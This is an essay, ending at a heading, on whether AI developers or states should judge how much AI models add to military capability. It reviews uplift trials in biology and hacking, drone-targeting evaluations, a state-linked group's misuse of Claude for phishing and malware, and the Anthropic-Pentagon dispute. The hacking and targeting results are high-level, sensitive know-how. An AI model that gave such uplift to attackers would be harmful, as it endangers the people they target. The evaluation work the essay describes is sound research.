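# Whether developers or states should judge how much AI models add to military capability

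## What military uplift is and which decisions it raises

Military uplift is the amount by which an AI model raises an actor's ability to carry out a military task, compared with what that actor could do without it. The task might be finding a person from scraps of social media, writing the software that steers a drone into a vehicle, or breaking into a ministry's network. The actor might be an army, an intelligence service, an armed group or one person with a laptop. General-purpose models can now help with all of these tasks, so somebody has to judge how much a given model adds and whether to restrict any of its capabilities. Some people think states should make these judgements through their defence and export authorities. Others think developers must assess and restrict their own models without waiting for a state to do it.

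People use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments on people who use AI, collects some of its definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Security Institute uses the word for gains by bad actors on harmful tasks. OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no human users.

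### The definition

A stricter definition treats uplift as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(the actor completes the task with the model) − P(the actor completes the task without it)

An uplift figure is meaningful only if it specifies the actor, the task and the baseline, which is what the actor could already achieve without the model. In an invented example, an armed group with two hobbyist programmers has a 10 per cent chance of producing working guidance software for an attack drone within six months. With a model, its chance is 40 per cent, an uplift of 30 percentage points. For a national missile bureau doing the same job, the same model raises the chance from 97 to 99 per cent, an uplift of 2 points. This is why *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends starting from an explicit threat model that states who the attacker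 is, what they have to work with and what they want to do.

The baseline is easy to set too low. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, include open documents, search engines and commodity software in it, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives its control group, the people without the model, a search engine. The baseline should now arguably include AI models that anyone can download. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had models write software for a simulated drone that drops a payload on a marked, stationary target. Software from Anthropic's best models landed essentially every drop within five metres, while software from Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, did so for 83 per cent of drops. Someone with Kimi K3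 would therefore gain rather little on that task from a restricted American model, even if the American score looks alarming on its own. For many military tasks the true baseline is also secret, because it depends on what an adversary's engineers or a country's air defences can already do.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, rather than as the difference between them. A rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent is fivefold but adds only four successes per thousand attempts, while a rise from 50 to 90 per cent is less than twofold but adds four hundred. The difference is therefore the better guide for counting attacks. The ratio has one advantage: it becomes infinite when the actor could not have done the task at all without the model, and Vaccaro and colleagues say such cases need the closest scrutiny.

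### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that testers give to a model on its own, so the score is neither of the two probabilities in the definition. To relate the score to those probabilities, Vaccaro and colleagues call for an experiment with at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people working with the model. They also point out that in red-teaming, testers try to coax harmful output from a model and usually stop once it appears, without checking whether a person could use it or could have found the same thing on the web.

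A model's benchmark scores can differ widely from the help it gives people in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet without AI; the rest also had leading models from three companies, with safety classifiers switched off. Such models were outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory 5.2 per cent of the model group finished the core sequence, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group, which is not a significant difference. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. In a pooled analysis, the estimated gain on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

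Measured uplift depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer instead of a laboratory bench, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

Uplift also depends on who uses the model and when. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of hacking with 157 participants. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. A few months later, the RAND team tried the same challenges on newer models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding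 agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. This implies an uplift of close to 100 percentage points on the harder chains for a novice who can install the program, compared with almost none in the trial. However, no defender was monitoring the targets, and defenders can use the same agents.

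There is less evidence about uplift for conventional weapons, such as drones and missiles, than for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. One of Anthropic's models located photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best players of the geography game GeoGuessr, who were tested on different images. This compares a model with people, whereas measuring uplift would mean comparing an analyst who has the model with the same analyst without it. Anthropic states that "we do not measure uplift directly". The company regards its drone scores as a lower bound, because the models worked without internet access or a human partner. That is reasonable for capability but not for uplift, because a group that cannot get explosives or airframes may gain nothing from better software. Anthropic itself expects material limits to hold many actors back.

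### Uplift to adversaries and usefulness at home

Military uplift is calculated by the same subtraction whether the user is a hostile intelligence service or the army of the developer's own country. Governments want the uplift to be small for the hostile service and large for the army.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hostile group whose methods fit Russian state espionage. The group used Claude, Anthropic's model, to run phishing campaigns and to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering the product. Anthropic's investigators think of uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without, in speed, scale and depth. They have no control group, so they estimate uplift by judging what the same people would have managed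 without AI. Anthropic expects small non-state groups to gain expertise they never had, and states to get past a shortage of analysts and engineers.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the US military was using Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation (Amodei, 2026). A week later, in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude to identify targets during strikes on Iran.

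Whether a model is helping an adversary or a home or allied military depends on which country is judging. Washington regards a Chinese developer's home military as an adversary, and Beijing regards an American developer's the same way. A developer also cannot always treat the two cases separately, since a filter that blocks drone-guidance code for every customer also blocks it for an engineer in an allied army.

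### Who the actors are

Developers train the models and run the services through which most people use them. Twelve had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

Defence ministries buy models, decide how soldiers use them, and know more about weapons and enemies than anyone outside government. The US ministry now calls itself the Department of War, though many people still call it the Pentagon.

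Export authorities decide what may leave the country and who may receive it. In the United States, the State Department controls defence articles and services under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department controls civilian and dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Signals intelligence agencies intercept communications and protect those of their own government, so they are the state's specialists in breaking into networks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has taken a key role in a voluntary federal programme for testing AI models, and a top NSA official wants access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

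Civilian testing bodies evaluate models but do not command troops or collect intelligence. The American one, in the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and NIST's page of the same name describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials say the White House recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The UK institute commissioned the RAND hacking trial and also takes its own measurements. In February 2026 it estimated that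 the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### Four decisions

People arguing about who should judge military uplift often treat four decisions as one: measuring a capability, setting the threshold at which it matters, restricting access, and deciding how a state's own forces use the model. A different body could make each decision.

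Measuring means finding out what a model, or a person using it, can do. Organisations other than ministries and developers can do this. In the hacking trial, a civilian institute funded the experiment and an outside research organisation ran it, using models from three companies.

Measurement can't settle how much uplift is too much, so someone has to choose which actor to worry about and how much help to tolerate. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, reports that developers have largely settled on a "non-expert uplift" threshold for biology. That threshold fits a lone terrorist much better than a foreign missile bureau full of experts. For hacking, the US government has given the choice to a spy agency, the NSA. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register,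 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process. The Director of the NSA then determines the threshold at which a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model".

Restricting access is a separate power. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but the order bars reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The NSA could therefore judge that a model is over the threshold, and the order would not stop the developer from releasing it. Developers do much of the restricting themselves. After finding misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, automatic filters that detect and block requests related to weapons development. An export authority can also restrict access, as the US did with its 2026 export order on Claude Mythos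 5 and Fable 5.

A defence ministry could decide alone how the state's own forces use a model, a legislature could set limits by statute, or a vendor could write limits into its terms of sale. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over vendor limits in 2026.

A reason for giving an organisation a role in one of these decisions may not justify giving it a role in the others. If only a defence ministry knows what an adversary can already do, that is a good reason to involve it in measuring uplift, but a much weaker reason to let it decide what a company sells to the public. Likewise, a developer's early access to its own model makes it the natural first tester, but that does not mean it should choose how much risk everybody else must bear.

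### The two positions

The strongest case for letting states judge is that assessing military capability is part of defending a country, and a government answers to the public for defence in a way that a company does not. Only states have the secret information needed for a realistic baseline, and only states can bind every developer at once. A company that sets its own limit is guessing about national security, and a less careful competitor can undermine that limit the next day.

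The case for letting developers judge starts with timing. A developer has the model before anyone else, sees how customers use it and can change what it refuses within days. Governments are slower, often lack the staff and legal powers to assess models, and may want the capability for themselves. If the judgement is left to them, a model may be released before its military uplift is known, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

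The two camps disagree over accountability, expertise, secret information and the risk that no one acts. Accountability seems to be the strongest argument for leaving the judgement to states. AI companies now recruit specialists in chemical weapons and dirty bombs. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* compares their work to that of international verification officers, except that the officers answer to governments and operate under treaties. Yet the US government's judgement is hard to inspect. The law firm behind the site WSGR Data Advisor expects the NSA's threshold process to run as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics when it finalised the framework in August 2026.

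Developers and states each have part of the expertise needed to judge military uplift. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds that private firms are ahead of the public sector at every stage of producing AI, and that governments increasingly rely on them to modernise their militaries. But ministries and arms makers have most of the knowledge about military systems, such as how an air defence battery fails. States have a clearer advantage where the answer depends on secret information. A developer can find out whether a model writes good guidance code, but perhaps not whether that code would work against the jammers an army actually has.

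Both camps worry that no one will act, but one wants the state to have a duty to act, while the other wants developers to move first. Inaction is a real possibility because developers and states can each treat military capability as someone else's responsibility. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the risks from advanced models, calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but leaves them out of its scope.

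## The argument that states should judge

The case for having states judge rests on four claims: that decisions about using force and arming others belong to bodies that voters can remove; that states bear the consequences of war; that states have threat information and legal powers that companies lack; and that a single authority can hold every company to the same standard. Some of these claims may be true of a government when others are not, so each needs to be tested separately.

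### Who holds the view now

The US Department of War has stated this view most bluntly. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no company would dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). A defence official quoted in Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* wanted only models "free from ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, objected to leaving military rules and policies "in the hands of one private company". Toh and Mullins (2026) start from this remark in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* and make a wider complaint about dependence on contractors.

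Some of the department's critics agree with it on the principle. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* condemns the Pentagon for labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but argues that elected representatives should set the limits on military AI, however wise a company's board is. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) calls military deployment "a question for legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics". The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to write limits into the fiscal year 2027 defence bill.

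These people mean different things by "the state". The Pentagon's officials mean the executive, which would use what it buys in any way the law allows, while the critics mostly mean the legislature, which would first have to decide what the law allows. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that Amodei refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because US law permits some domestic surveillance that Anthropic wanted to rule out. If Congress had already banned that surveillance, the two sides would have had much less to argue about.

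Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to governments and AI developers, is more concerned with who gets advance warning of a dangerous capability. Its paper *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) begins with the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models with strong hacking skills. In both cases, the developer alone chose which organisations got early access and therefore time to fix their defences. Scale AI thinks this may have been responsible, but that "private companies should not get to decide who is prepared". It wants the government to name the risks that concern it, developers to hand over models early, outside evaluators to build and run the tests, and the government to act on the findings.

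Scale AI has an interest in its own proposal, since it calls third-party evaluators "the backbone" of the scheme and already does this kind of work with the American testing body CAISI and with the British and Korean governments. Its complaint about early access is still fair, because a power company left off a developer's list has nobody to appeal to. But the proposal would move much of the measuring from one group of private companies to another, and the state would decide only what to measure and what to do about the results.

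### Whether voters can control the decision

The claim about voters has a long history in political theory. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke called a commonwealth's authority over war, peace and alliances the "federative power". He thought fixed laws were much less able to guide this power than to guide domestic affairs, so its holders needed discretion. He also made them answerable to the legislature, which could take the power back and punish abuses. People who now call defence a sovereign prerogative, meaning a matter reserved to the state, often keep Locke's case for discretion but leave out this accountability to the legislature.

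American constitutional law contains a similar idea. After National Guard troops killed students at Kent State University in 1970, other students asked the federal courts to supervise the Guard's training, weapons and orders. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the request by five votes to four in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973). Chief Justice Burger wrote that decisions on the composition, training, equipping and control of a military force belong to branches "periodically subject to electoral accountability". He also relied on the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress provide for arming the militia. On this argument, company directors should not choose an army's equipment either, because they are also unelected.

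I think that stretches the case.

A company that declines to sell to an army does not bind it as a court order would, because the army can buy elsewhere. Burger also left courts able to hear claims about specific unlawful conduct by soldiers, so even in 1973 the elected branches did not have final authority over every military matter. The ruling concerned how a state equips its own forces. It does not cover who should measure a model's capabilities, or whether a company may refuse to help the general public with drone guidance.

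A harder problem is that voters can punish only the decisions they know about. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue to obtain the military's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is classified. Legislators can also be shut out, or fail to act. In the week of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) released a letter telling Hegseth that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use deadly force, but a senator's letter isn't binding. Tech Policy Press' *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* notes that proposals for congressional guardrails have made little progress.

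None of this makes a company more accountable than a ministry. Voters can't remove a chief executive, even when every contract is public. They can still hold a president who runs a secretive ministry to account at elections, and congressional committees can question officials behind closed doors. *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) expresses distrust of both sides and argues for renovating democratic institutions instead. The claim about voters is therefore a much stronger argument for a legislature that sets limits in public than for deference to an agency that sets them in secret.

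### The duty to review new weapons

International law already requires many states to judge military technology. The requirement is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that more than 170 states are parties to the protocol.

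The duty can extend to software that doesn't fire weapons itself. A "means of warfare" includes equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability, and Buchan counts AI systems that help choose targets. One of his examples is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected members of armed groups as potential bombing targets, which human analysts then check. Software that only helps an aircraft navigate falls outside the definition. On this reading, a state party whose army used a language model to identify targets, as US Central Command reportedly used Claude in Iran, would have to review the model before using it, and again after any update that materially changed what it could do.

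*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that a state buying a weapon must carry out its own review and may not simply rely on the manufacturer's view of the weapon's legality or on another state's evaluation. The state should get all the relevant data from the vendor before it buys, and its reviewers should have the power to order further tests. This division of labour is sensible for AI too, with the company supplying facts about its product and the state deciding whether its forces may use it.

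Few states seem to review weapons, and Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to do so. The United States is not a party to the protocol and conducts reviews under its own policy, which it could change. That policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems", so a model that recommends targets might not be reviewed unless it counted as an integral part of a weapon. Most reviews take place in secret, and Lawand and colleagues find no obligation to publish the results. However, they reported in 2006 that most American reviews were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests.

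Article 36 also requires states to judge whether a weapon is legal, not how much it adds to military capability. A lawful guidance system may add far more to an army's capability than an unlawful weapon. The duty begins only when a state takes an interest in the technology. If a company releases a model that helps armed groups build drones, and no army has studied or bought it, Article 36 does not require anyone to review it.

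Still, a legal review could lead to some of the same restrictions that companies now set. Buchan writes that AI is hard to review because developers cannot always explain its behaviour, the training data may not resemble the battlefield, some systems keep learning after deployment, and an enemy can deceive AI systems. If technical experts cannot reassure the reviewers on these points, the reviewers may allow only defensive uses or require direct human control at all times. The second condition is close to Anthropic's refusal to supply models for fully autonomous weapons, except that a state would be imposing it on its own army.

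### Consequences, information and legal powers

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens will hesitate to go to war if their consent is required, because they will have to fight, pay for the war and repair the damage. He wrote that a ruler who treats the country as his own property gives up none of his pleasures and can go to war for trivial reasons. An AI developer's shareholders may be just as insulated from a war that the company's product makes easier to start.

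A state can even suffer for a company's decisions it had no part in. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which found that they treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If a rival government sees a private release as a national military advance, it will aim its response at the country rather than the company. That gives the country's government a good claim to be involved, but it does not make the government's judgement accurate or give a voice to people abroad against whom the capability would be used.

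A more practical argument is that governments have information that companies lack. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue that the US government should take formal responsibility for evaluating what hostile states and other dangerous actors could do with the most advanced models. Some of this work may need data that only governments hold, such as classified intelligence, law enforcement records and readings from government systems. Hostile states may also be building models very different from commercial products, which a company would not discover by testing its own. Zelikow and colleagues also say that companies should not judge their own work.

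But they also concede that government agencies may lack the expertise or infrastructure to do all the work themselves, and they want companies and outside research groups to help. Scale AI was harsher in May 2026, saying that the US government had no standing, independent capacity to evaluate new models and depended too heavily on developers to disclose risks. The information claim is therefore a good reason for the state to take part in measurement, but not to do it alone.

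Zelikow and colleagues also separate measurement from the decision about how much risk to accept. Their evaluators would inform democratic decisions that weigh the dangers against the benefits. An intelligence agency that both measured a capability and set the threshold for acceptable risk would combine two jobs they want to keep apart.

A state has legal powers to compel a developer, while a developer can only refuse. In the Anthropic dispute, US officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes new federal procurement rules, still being prepared, that would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Not every public authority has such powers. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military,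 defence or national security purposes, so, as Constantin points out, a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on. National defence ministries in Europe could still judge, but the EU's civilian AI regulator could not.

### One standard, set by an interested party

Developers set different limits on military use. PBS's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* quotes Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept all lawful military applications. If a stricter developer turns a customer away, the customer can go to one of these companies instead. A state could prevent this by applying the same rule to every developer.

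A state could also apply the same lax rule to everyone. According to Constantin, Michael wants the Pentagon to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way", and suggests that the free market and conversations with industry can deal with any harms. If that policy applied to all suppliers, the standard would be uniform but would add nothing to existing law. If companies chose their own limits instead, at least one of them might be cautious.

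The Pentagon is hardly neutral about capabilities it wants to buy. *Demonstrating Restraint* records that it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million in 2025. A ministry that has built a targeting process around a model has reasons to find the model safe enough, just as the developer that sold it does. This conflict of interest is sharpest when a state judges how its own forces should use AI. A defence ministry has good reason to be careful when it judges whether a model would help a hostile state, and its self-interest may even make it a better judge of that than the developer. But both questions can concern the same capability, such as drone guidance.

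Governments' behaviour towards international rules supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, a UN conference on conventional weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia, and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final text. Because the conference works by consensus, states settled for an undertaking to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain unclear. Many states wanted a treaty, and those that opposed one may have had honest objections. But the result left two major military powers free to judge their own autonomous weapons.

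### Which state should judge?

A large developer has customers in dozens of countries, whose governments will disagree about what counts as dangerous. Article 36 offers a workable answer for a state's own forces, because each state reviews what it adopts and none can rely on another's approval. Decisions about access are harder to divide among states. If the US government wants a capability blocked worldwide and the German government wants it for air defence, the developer cannot obey both with one global setting. In practice it will obey the government with jurisdiction over its staff and data centres. For most leading developers that is the US government, which Germans cannot vote out of office.

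Zelikow and colleagues propose a coalition to reduce the problem. A small circle of allied governments would assess threats and build defences together, starting from the cooperation between the American and British AI institutes, with wider circles for suppliers and other countries. The coalition could give allies a say in judgements that affect them and spread the cost of expertise. But it would do little for countries outside it, and a group of governments can set a secret threshold as easily as one government can.

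Some versions of the argument do not require the state to be democratic at all. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six things:

- which model outputs may inform which operations
- how tasks are divided among models and reviewers
- when a model is replaced, updated or rolled back
- what the system refuses to do
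- the logs and records that allow a later audit
- final approval of any action

The definition does not mention elections, so it would entitle dictatorships and democracies to the same control over a supplier. Wei works at a university in China, and the Chinese government could adopt the paper's recommendations as readily as the US government could.

If the state is not democratic, the claim about voters fails, and so does Kant's point about consequences, because the people who decide on war are not the ones who suffer its consequences. The state may still have the best intelligence, strong legal powers and the ability to impose a single standard. Those are reasons to expect its judgements to be effective, but they give a foreign company no moral reason to defer to them. A developer might reasonably refuse to arm such a government even if that government considered the refusal lawless. Democracies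 can also become less democratic or break their own laws, so the argument does not support a developer's promise to follow "the state" in every future case.

### The charge of a private veto

Critics say Anthropic gave itself a veto over national defence by restricting how the military could use Claude. According to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026), the military has always bought technology from private industry, including radar, jet engines and GPS, and none of it came with "corporate veto power over military use". The article adds that elected leaders, unlike contractors, answer to voters for the use of force.

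Officials illustrated the danger with a hypothetical missile attack in which the military wants Claude's help to shoot the missile down. One official said Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this account was "patently false" and that it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Whatever Amodei said, the example shows why the charge worries people, who don't want the military to have to consult a company while a missile is in the air.

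The usual reply is that a vendor's limits bind only its own product. Anthropic's restrictions stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for two purposes but left it free to pursue both with other tools, so they were not a veto. According to DW, Amodei acknowledged that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Wiblin, a podcast host who rejects the claim that Anthropic acted undemocratically, notes that its contract with the Pentagon already included the restrictions, so the state had agreed to them. A federal judge later held that the military has wide latitude to choose its suppliers but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to news reports quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026).

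Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find targets, supports the reply. Google left in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and Toh and Mullins describe how Palantir quickly took over the contract. The programme later produced the Maven Smart System, which has supported strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Google kept its own staff out of the work but had no lasting effect on whether the military did it.

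The reply is weaker when a supplier is hard to replace. According to Axios, Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work in February 2026. Michael said in September that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic and would finish by the end of the month, but Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The military could leave Anthropic, but doing so took more than half a year, and in the missile example it would have had minutes.

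The rest of the charge therefore depends on when a company sets its limits. If it states them before a sale, the military can look for another supplier or decline to build anything important on the product. If the company changes its terms or withdraws its model once operations depend on it, the military may not find an alternative in time. Wei and Shu add a less visible version of this problem, in which a routine update changes what a model will refuse and its military users find out only when they need the model. Requiring companies to give long notice of changes, and to keep an agreed version running in the meantime, would meet most of this objection while leaving them free to refuse new work.

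Governments can also reduce their dependence on private suppliers. Wei and Shu propose that states own the software layer that assigns tasks, applies restrictions and records decisions, with commercial models as replaceable parts beneath it. Their test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. The design is conceptual, and nobody has shown that a force could swap leading models without losing capability. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own technical expertise and control over data, which they accept would be expensive. They point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System although taxpayers paid for its development, so the government would still depend on private suppliers even if every AI developer dropped its restrictions.

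The planned procurement rules would end the private veto more directly, because a vendor that has granted irrevocable rights can no longer refuse a lawful use. They would also remove a safeguard. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argues that the Pentagon should have ultimate authority over lawful use, but that technical limits built into a model can be a useful backstop against misuse, error and unintended escalation. A legislature could require such limits itself, and a supplier that enforced them would then be carrying out public policy.

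## The argument that developers should judge without waiting

The US Congress has not yet passed limits on military AI for suppliers to enforce, and American companies release new models every few months. People who want developers to judge military uplift themselves start from this delay. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer sees a new capability before anyone else.
2. It knows better than anyone else how its model fails.
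3. It controls access until release, and cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once it has published them.
4. Anyone who can foresee serious harm and prevent it cheaply has a duty to do so, even where no law requires it.

The conclusion that developers should judge without waiting could mean that a company has a duty to test its models, to tell the state what it finds, or to restrict what the public can do with them. It could also mean that a company has a right to refuse an army as a customer. The premises support a duty to test much better than they support a right to refuse.

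### What a developer knows and controls

A developer sees its model first, but it finds only the capabilities it looks for. A company that never tests whether its model can steer a drone may learn from customers that it can. Developers also know only some of the ways their models fail. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Its developer might not predict the mistake but would know that the training data contained few deserts, which an army buying the finished system might not know.

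Control over access matters most because it lets a developer reverse a restriction. A company that blocks drone-guidance code on its own servers can unblock it the following week if the worry proves unfounded, but it cannot take back model weights once it has published them. When the evidence is unclear, this reversibility is a reason to restrict a capability first and study it afterwards.

### When foresight creates a duty

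The law of negligence has long tied duties to foresight. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

B < P × L

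A developer can prevent only the harm that its own model makes more likely, so for military uplift P is the increase in probability that the model causes. In the earlier invented example, a model raises an armed group's chance of producing drone software from 10 to 40 per cent. If the software would lead to $50 million of damage, the model adds 0.3 × $50 million, or $15 million, of expected harm. If a filter could remove the model's help at a cost of $2 million in lost sales and blocked legitimate work, the developer should install it.

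In real cases, nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an attack, and courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for a crime that a customer commits deliberately. Professional ethics requires more than liability law. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. If an employer overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. But the code binds individuals rather than companies, and most people who build AI models do not belong to the society.

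Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), every business should avoid contributing to human rights abuses and address those it is involved in. In armed conflict, it should also respect international humanitarian law. This responsibility exists "independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. A developer therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that no agency asked for a test. However, the principles create no new legal obligations, so a company that ignores them may face only criticism.

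The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' 2022 note *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* applies the principles to weapons and to dual-use software such as cloud services. Many arms makers answer that their government's export approval settles whether a sale is acceptable. The group disagrees because governments have their own motives for approving exports. They rely on arms companies to equip their forces, want the economic benefits, and use weapons sales to keep allies. Courts may not correct a bad decision either. A French appeals court held that export licensing was inseparable from foreign policy and so exempt from judicial scrutiny. The group wants companies to assess the risks in every case, whatever the state decides. Its *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the same principles to those who buy and use AI, including states, so an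 army should still make its own assessment when the developer has made one.

The principles concern harm to people rather than military capability. A model could greatly help an army strike lawful targets without leading to any abuse that its developer would have to prevent. On this view, a company measures uplift to work out who might suffer from it.

### Testing and telling the state

The case for a duty to test is very strong. A developer that has not tested its model cannot tell whether a precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Testing also takes nothing away from customers or governments, so it does not raise the worry about private vetoes. The United Nations principles call for an assessment before a product launch, again when circumstances change (such as when social tensions rise), and periodically after that. Under the principles, companies should also consult the people who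 might be harmed or, where that is impossible, independent experts. A developer cannot realistically consult the future victims of a drone attack, so for military uplift it would usually need the experts.

A duty to tell the state is nearly as strong. It places little burden on the developer and gives the government a chance to prepare. Military suppliers already benefit from similar candour under American law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor can escape liability for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

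A government told that a model is very good at finding targets may decide to buy the capability rather than restrict it. A developer with customers in many countries also has to choose which governments to tell. The UN principles ask companies whose work poses severe risks to report formally on those risks without endangering the people affected, so parts of a report on weapons capabilities might have to stay confidential.

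### Restricting the public and refusing an army

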